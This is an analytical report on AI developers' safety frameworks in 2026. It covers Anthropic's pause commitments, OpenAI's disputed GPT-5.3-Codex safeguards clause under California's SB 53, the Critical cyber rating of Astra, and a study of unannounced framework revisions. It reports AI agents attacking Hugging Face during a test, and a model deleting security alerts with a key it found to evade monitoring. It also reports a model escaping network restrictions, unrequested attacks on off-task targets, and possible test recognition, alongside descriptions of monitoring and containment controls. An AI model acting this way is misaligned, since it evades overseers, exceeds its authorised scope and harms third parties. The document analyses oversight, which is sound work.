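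The Trust's stronger power is that it appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. That could matter a great deal in a dispute, but the seven co-founders can together dissolve the Trust if a majority of the shareholders' votes supports them, according to WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in the article that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" if they disagreed over whether to hold back an advanced model for more tests.

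After Anthropic went public in November, each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the company had warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that adopt no similar constraints. Anthropic deserves credit for the warning, but shareholders would want to avoid that slowdown in a dispute of the kind Tallarita imagines.

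### Slowing down without a rule

Earlier in April, Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and acknowledged that this had already been true under version 3.0. The statement addressed the fear that the company had ruled out pausing, but it did not specify when Anthropic would have to pause, which others wanted to know.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become more worried because AI was starting to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

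The essay proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by the end of November it had begun working with such evaluators. But thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which had made the same pledge, was giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Within three months, Anthropic had begun to scale back a promise that was newer and much less demanding than its commitment to pause.

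The delay that Amodei announced in his second essay, on 30 November, is the best evidence so far of how Anthropic acts without its commitment to pause. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models, and postponed the training to give itself time to meet them. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary, adds that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at flagging misuse.

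Anthropic did this while its rivals kept going. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic had argued in February that it could not promise to slow down alone, yet it did slow down alone nine months later. Karnofsky's side can reasonably cite this as proof that a company with flexible rules may still act with restraint. But the February argument was about open-ended pauses, and a leading company can absorb a six-week delay. Anthropic also chose the length and the standard itself, and can change both. An outsider cannot tell in January whether it has resumed too early.

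Amodei still rejects a general halt, but adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". The old commitment, in version 2.2, required Anthropic to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. Amodei's statement instead depends on Anthropic's leaders concluding that safe development is impossible, and they can remain unsure of that indefinitely. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise that moment and act on it.

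Amodei now wants the law to bind AI companies. He proposes that regulators be able to block a model's release and its training or use inside a company, and he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Binding law is a natural response to time inconsistency, because a company can't amend a statute when a deadline approaches. It would also address Anthropic's worry about rivals, who would have to obey the same rule.

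Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off, and predicted that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks a slower pace is not enough and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Until Congress passes a law, Anthropic's restraint depends on decisions the company can reverse by itself.

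## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over what the written rule required

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, when a California law already required AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking that law by ignoring a requirement in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the requirement. It explained what it had meant without changing the text, whereas Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds.

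### A High rating without proof

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI relied on three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with real flaws, and Cyber Range, in which a model must break into a simulated network from start to finish. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and solved 80% of the Cyber Range scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

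OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers, including monitoring and identity checks for some users. The dispute is about the framework's requirement for safeguards against misalignment. That requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, where a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. News coverage, however, tended to treat the safeguards as a condition of release.

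OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks, in which it has to show that its safeguards are good enough. The two sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about whether the framework required more.

### The clause and its two readings

The framework sets out each threshold in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The row for High cyber capability includes these entries:

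| Column | Wording relevant to the dispute |
|---|---|
| Associated risk of severe harm | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass safeguards such as sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |

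Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. It includes manipulating people where the attack requires it.

The critics read the safeguards column as written and conclude that a High rating alone requires the safeguards. OpenAI applies the condition in the risk column to the safeguards as well. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

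OpenAI's reading makes sense as an account of the rule's purpose. If a depot's notice listed "heavy lorries can slide off the ramp in icy weather" under "risk" and "heavy lorries must fit chains" under "precaution", few people would insist on chains when there was no ice. OpenAI also calls its safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that they are unnecessary where the risk can't arise.

But the wording favours the critics. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and could have put autonomy there too. A separate table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. If the cyber clause applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that table beyond making that response mandatory.

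An appendix to the framework is a bigger problem for OpenAI's reading. It lists several claims that a developer can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument within the safeguards case, where it would have to support the argument with evaluations of long-range autonomy. If the safeguards requirement applied only to models with this autonomy, a developer could never meet the requirement by showing that its model lacked the capability.

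In April 2025, before anything depended on how the clause was read, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This is also the critics' reading. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, finds no ambiguity in the clause, which goes slightly too far because the risk column gives OpenAI's reading some support. Still, the critics' reading fits the document better.

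### What the proxy tests measured

On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, and the company had no direct test for that. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, that it was working on evaluations for this ability. Ten months later, it still lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" and relied on proxies. It named one in the system card, TerminalBench, which tests models on practical command-line tasks such as configuring a server.

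A job like that has a clear goal and a definite end, whereas an autonomous attack might take days, during which the model would have to choose its own intermediate goals and recover from failures. A low score would have been reassuring, because a model that couldn't configure a server would be unlikely to manage such an attack. But according to thezvi, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI hadn't said what score would indicate long-range autonomy, so it is hard to see how this result could show that the model lacked it.

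Other results in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought its Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and then finished the task. This behavior is uncomfortably close to the danger described in the risk column, where a model evades monitoring.

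On the other hand, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security company Irregular. When it stopped early in Irregular's other challenges, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. A model that needs this much prompting to continue is probably not ready to run a campaign alone.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). That may well be true, but a model can have an ability it didn't demonstrate. OpenAI had applied the High rating for cyber capability because it couldn't rule the ability out, yet it resolved the same kind of doubt about autonomy in its own favour.

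thezvi argues that OpenAI should therefore have treated the model as autonomous too, and that even on its own reading it owed the safeguards. This is a strong argument about consistency but a weaker one about the text, because the framework contains no rule for uncertain cases of long-range autonomy. Without one, OpenAI's reading rewards it for not having built the test. In the depot, the driver would be leaving the chains off on a February morning because nobody had bought a thermometer.

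### When the reading decides the case

A test result can be used to decide a case only after someone has settled what the rule requires. The two readings lead to different conclusions in two of the three possible situations for a model with High cyber capability.

| Evidence about long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | OpenAI must have the safeguards | OpenAI must have the safeguards |
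| The model lacks it | The duty applies, but OpenAI can cite the lack of autonomy to help satisfy it | No duty |
| Nobody can tell | OpenAI must have the safeguards | The framework doesn't specify; OpenAI assumed no duty |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row of the table. More runs of TerminalBench would not have changed its row, and no score could have shown which column to use. OpenAI's defence relied on a test result that was relevant only under the reading of the rule the company had already chosen.

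That choice had much the same effect as an amendment. Adding the autonomy condition to the safeguards column would clearly have loosened the policy, because some High models would no longer need the safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to review the change. The framework lets the group decide whether an unclear case falls under the policy, but sets no procedure for deciding what a clause means. OpenAI announced its interpretation in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose safeguard requirements it reduced.

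OpenAI may still have been sincere. The autonomy condition wasn't new, since the words "in conjunction with" had been in the risk column since April 2025. OpenAI also disclosed the problem voluntarily. But claims about what a company privately intended are hard to check. An internal document that applied the same reading before the model existed would have been much better evidence.

### The duty under California law

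Voluntary policies usually can't be legally enforced, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The law targets catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the law's requirements a low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

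OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Its position is probably stronger on honesty than on compliance. If the critics are right about the clause, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, even if unintentionally. But it explained in the system card how it interpreted the clause and what its monitoring could not do, which makes it harder to argue that it misled readers.

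Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that sets out the Midas Project's side of the case. For a company then valued at $730 billion, the fine matters far less than a public finding that it broke the law. thezvi would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid the fine.

No authority appears to have made such a finding. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. State authorities have since acted on a different matter, the attack OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July, but their actions do not settle what the February clause meant. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company in August, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its test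 environment was isolated. Mission Local reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the attack.

### Reading ambiguity against the author

Contract law has a principle for cases like this, called *contra proferentem*. If a term is still ambiguous after a court has tried other ways of interpreting it, the court reads it against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly and the other party usually had no chance to. OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and gained from the interpretation. It also published the framework partly so that governments and the public could trust the company to comply, and they can rely only on the published wording.

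A safety framework isn't a contract, though, and SB 53 attaches penalties to violating it. In criminal cases, courts may resolve a real ambiguity in the defendant's favor, because it is unfair to punish people for breaking a rule they could not have understood. The SB 53 penalties are civil, but a judge might still be somewhat reluctant to impose them when the rule is ambiguous. The fairness argument is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself and could have amended it before the launch. Nathan Calvin complained at the time that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated it first.

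A more practical objection is that strict readings would lead companies to promise less. thezvi is convinced that OpenAI broke the rule, but notes that the law in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. A developer with a vague framework would have had nothing to violate. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed RSP stayed outside the legal requirement.

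This is good evidence that companies write less detailed rules when the law can enforce them. It is weaker evidence against strict interpretation, since Anthropic published the document before anyone had argued over GPT-5.3-Codex. If lenient interpretation lets a company settle every ambiguity in its own favour, a detailed framework gives outsiders little more protection than a vague one. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards, which would remove much of the incentive to be vague.

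Until that happens, a reasonable compromise is to interpret ambiguous rules against the developer for the current model and let the developer clarify the text for later ones. OpenAI could then have openly adopted its autonomy condition for later models, but GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed a Safeguards Report before large-scale internal use. The company had neither the monitoring nor the autonomy tests to support such a report, so this might have caused a significant delay, which is roughly what the framework was meant to do when safeguards weren't ready.

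### Whether OpenAI changed the wording

OpenAI said in February that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In March it applied High cyber safeguards to *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its first general-purpose model to have them. In August it was still preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and does not appear to have published one since.

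By then, the autonomy condition was a weaker defense for OpenAI. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack shows how quickly a finding that a model lacks autonomy can stop being useful for its successors, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models involved were newer.

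*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. By August, it was monitoring all agentic use of its unreleased Astra model, including in training, and could interrupt risky activity. These safeguards were much closer to what the critics had wanted in February, but OpenAI introduced them for a more dangerous model and did not concede the critics' reading of the clause.

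The promised clarification needed only a few extra words in one bullet point. If OpenAI had published them before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, outsiders could have objected before it relied on its interpretation of the rule again.

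## OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability and the Astra models

Six months after OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, it announced that a newer model, Astra, might be Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework and the only one at which the framework mentions halting development. OpenAI slowed some of its work, resumed it, and released Astra within four weeks of the first warning. It also said it would rewrite the framework.

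### What the framework requires at Critical

OpenAI considers a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. For models at this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

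So the framework does require OpenAI to halt development, but only until it has written a standard. After that, development can continue if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company could write a list of controls quickly, so the strictness of the rule depends on how demanding the list is. The April 2025 framework has an appendix with detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained at the time that the sections on safeguards hardly mentioned how much assurance they had to provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

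The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a Critical level that was harder to reach but had stricter consequences.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks using unknown flaws | Across "all software projects" | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| New kind of attack from a general goal | Counts as Critical | The same |
| Consequence for development | Stop, unless safeguards bring the measured risk down to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then continue with sufficient safeguards |

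OpenAI had reason to drop its 2023 rule. Under that rule, it would have measured the remaining risk by rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards attached, a method it later called flawed. But the rule at least set a level that the safeguards had to achieve.

### From doubt to designation

In July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the finding was preliminary and not yet a Critical rating.

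Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, which is partly right. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and this arguably covers a model that OpenAI can't rule out as Critical. But the requirement to halt applies to models that have reached the threshold, and the framework has no general rule for treating uncertain cases as if they had. OpenAI acted on its doubt earlier than the text clearly required, but it did not halt all work and let work that met the new controls continue.

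On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, so it is hard to know how much of the slowdown the threshold alone would have caused.

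The same post introduced a monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI said the overhead was roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. It requires this monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. The framework has no comparable requirement for High models in training, so in this respect OpenAI's practice is now stricter than its written rule.

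On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and, in the same post, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. AFP reported that the rollout began with selected customers on 3 September.

The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

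The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and a company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many. To its credit, OpenAI chose the higher rating anyway. It had been less strict in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, when it resolved its doubts about autonomy in its own favour. But the Critical rating was easier to accept by September, because OpenAI announced it together with the finding that Astra was safe enough to release.

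### Whether OpenAI had a Critical standard before it resumed

OpenAI says it restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. That may have satisfied the rule, which requires the company to specify a standard but not to publish it. The first public account of the safeguards a Critical cyber model needs came on 1 September, after the restart, and consists of two aims. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the kind of attacks the threshold describes, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

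Neither aim has a pass mark, but under the framework's procedure OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure for each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. OpenAI published results for Astra without the thresholds.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a big improvement but may still be too high. If an attacker could try ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and account checks in addition to the model's refusals, so the true figure could be far lower. But without a pass mark for the whole system, set in advance, OpenAI can call almost any improvement sufficient.

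The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra between 7 and 28 August, while the model was only possibly Critical. If it had not yet finished its standard, it was developing a model that it soon afterwards placed above the threshold. OpenAI can fairly answer that the halt did not apply until it designated the model Critical. But then OpenAI controls when the halt begins as well as when it ends, because it decides when a possibly Critical model is designated Critical.

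None of this proves that OpenAI broke its rule. But OpenAI could have removed most of the uncertainty by publishing a short standard before it restarted the run, leaving out any details that would help attackers.

### Who decided, and what outsiders tested

OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In its August and September posts on Astra, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not report what the group recommended or whether the committee reviewed the decision.

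OpenAI's framework makes review by the Safety Advisory Group part of every release the framework covers. OpenAI's 18 November account of its risk management describes reviews at each stage of development, but says only that the determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may only mean that small research decisions don't all go to the group. If the November wording also covers releases, OpenAI has weakened a procedural rule without amending it.

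In August, OpenAI promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra. Its September post mentions external red-teaming (attempts by outsiders to defeat the safeguards) but does not name the testers or give their results, and leaves further details to the system card. The UK's AI Security Institute reported its own findings on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

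Those findings are hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's most reassuring results. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The institute ran a different simulation on a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

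Astra looked much safer than Sol in one test and much more dangerous in the other. Part of the explanation may be that the institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of what it starts. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's planted targets as a test, or OpenAI may have improved the model before release. In any case, a score of zero in one artificial setting was weak evidence that Astra would stay within its instructions elsewhere. OpenAI had other protections in place, and the institute's result doesn't show that the released product was unsafe, but it is a good reason to get outside results before a release.

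### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. No capability score prompted the pause. When a safeguard isn't working as expected, the framework requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. Stopping immediately went further than that clause requires.

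OpenAI also held back Astra's successor. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account, OpenAI confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is the clearest case in the sequence of a test result stopping a release, though the framework may not have required OpenAI to stop it. The framework's examples allow a developer to argue that a model is safe because it behaves well, because monitors would catch misbehavior, or because it lacks the access to do harm. A model that failed to meet the first condition might still be judged safe on the other grounds. OpenAI had written of Astra that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment", and it seems to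 have acted on that view with GPT-6.1, at some commercial cost.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. CNA reported that OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws, rated it Critical and gave it to a small group of vetted customers. Refusals can't be the main safeguard for a model whose purpose is the dangerous activity itself, so the safety argument has to depend mostly on choosing trustworthy customers and watching what they do. The framework permits this under the name "trust-based access". But OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security work, and each new customer makes the safety argument a little harder to sustain.

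The model also had a real benefit. OpenAI said its researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had begun to fix. When it restricted Astra in September, the company had acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A halt that lasted for years would leave such flaws for someone else to find. This is a decent argument for a narrow release, but it doesn't establish how good the vetting must be.

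### OpenAI's case for a new framework

In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped in July had no monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Most of the framework's requirements for High models apply only at release or large-scale internal use, so a model can cause harm during training or testing before they take effect. The July incident was good evidence of this gap, and OpenAI needed little more to justify stricter controls.

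Many of the new controls go beyond the old text. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests containment by having its strongest models try to break out. IT Home reports that a central "Control Room" can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in late September, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI had listed them among the processes it had introduced.

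Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group may clear a model because its automated scores stayed low. A safety case can shift the burden of proof to the developer, who has to argue that the model is safe enough, and a missing test leaves a gap in that argument. If OpenAI had been required to make a safety case, it could not have treated its lack of a proper autonomy test as a reason to assume that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no extra safeguards. But if the people who want to release the model also judge the argument, the document may just explain a decision they had already made.

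The framework's age is a weaker part of the argument. Axios reported that most of it dates to 2023, but OpenAI substantially rewrote it in April 2025, changing the wording of the Critical cyber threshold and promising to review the framework at least once a year. If the design was out of date by August 2026, OpenAI had had a recent chance to fix it.

### A rule rewritten when first reached

OpenAI paused work on Astra, and the threshold gave staff who wanted to slow down an agreed reason to do so. The company had also announced in 2025 that it would revise the framework before reaching Critical, so the plan to revise it was not a surprise. Critics can object that a rule has not constrained anyone if the company rewrites it the first time it applies, but these facts make that objection too strong as it stands.

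The update came too late. It was supposed to come before the first Critical model, so that OpenAI would choose its safeguards before it knew what they would delay. Instead, it chose them when Astra was nearly ready and customers and rivals were waiting. In those circumstances, even a careful company would find it hard to write a standard that its own model would fail.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May document on legal requirements, doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 text, with its Critical row unchanged, was therefore still in force when OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI has not yet formally loosened or tightened the rule. It has added controls and described them in blog posts, and it could withdraw most of them without amending the framework.

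OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team in July, describing the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, The Next Web reported. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, a database entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, adds that other groups took over the team's duties. Under the 2023 framework, the team ran the technical work and maintained the document. The 2025 version gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, so dissolving the team did not in itself break the rules. The same people may also have continued the work under other managers. But the timing was poor, because this team knew the framework best and the company first had to apply the framework's highest level a few weeks later.

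### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic could under the exception in its old pause commitment. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

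Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempted misuses, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60. OpenAI could drop to 70 and still be more protective than the rival. If the models are equally useful to attackers, those OpenAI blocks can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness prevents little harm. But if OpenAI's model is better at finding flaws, weaker safeguards would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. The condition about overall risk should rule that out, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

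This clause is better than an unannounced exception because everyone who relies on the framework can read the conditions in advance. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also prevents two developers from taking turns undercutting each other. But the clause still lets the least careful company set the minimum standard for the rest. And because a competitor's conduct triggers it, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards even if every test result for its own model had become more worrying.

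OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August or September posts on Astra. It might struggle to do so honestly, because a company that doesn't know its rivals' standards can hardly confirm rigorously that they are lower. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It wants shared thresholds for the industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

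Other companies' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way that needs no such confirmation. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that those models already create. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards seem adequate without any formal adjustment, and the framework would not require OpenAI to tell the public that this was the deciding factor.

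## How openly developers revise their frameworks, and what the law requires

OpenAI described its new controls for Astra in blog posts and did not change the text of its framework. When a developer does revise its framework, few people compare the two versions line by line, so most rely on the developer's account of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those accounts leave out.

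Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with their announcements, changelogs and redlines (copies with every edit marked). Seven had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

### How the study counts a change

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether it "must" do something or only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it. Zhu coded a commitment as relocated if it survived only in a companion document or a non-binding recommendation, and as an addition if it had no earlier counterpart. If a change strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened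 it in others, Zhu coded the change as a weakening.

Zhu counted a change as material if it went beyond rewording and altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound, what the developer would disclose or what followed from a result. For each material change, Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. The changes from version 2.2 to 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP include examples of all three possible answers.

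| What Anthropic dropped | What a reader could learn from its account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to delete model weights in some circumstances | Anthropic was replacing its hardest unilateral commitments with more realistic ones | Announced |
| A full assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold | Anthropic had a new reporting schedule, but not that the old trigger was gone | Partially announced |
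| A list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Nothing | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer does not identify in its account of a revision. Partially announced changes count as unidentified on the strict reading but not on the lenient one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework contained 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27.

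- Strict rate: (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86, or 67%
- Lenient rate: 27 ÷ 86, or 31%

Anthropic's account of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was withdrawing its commitment to pause. That change counts no more toward the rate than the removal of the list of capabilities, so a high rate doesn't mean that a developer hid its most important change.

### What developers left out

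xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could calculate rates for only eight of the twelve pairs. They contained 392 material changes. The developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of them on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Counting by section of the document instead of by individual commitment lowers these figures to 49% and 20%.

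Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This figure excludes 173 additions. Counting every addition as a tightening would lower the share of changes that loosened a framework to about 48%. That would be too generous, since a new promise to "consider" something would then cancel out the loss of a firm duty, but the 75% alone makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were.

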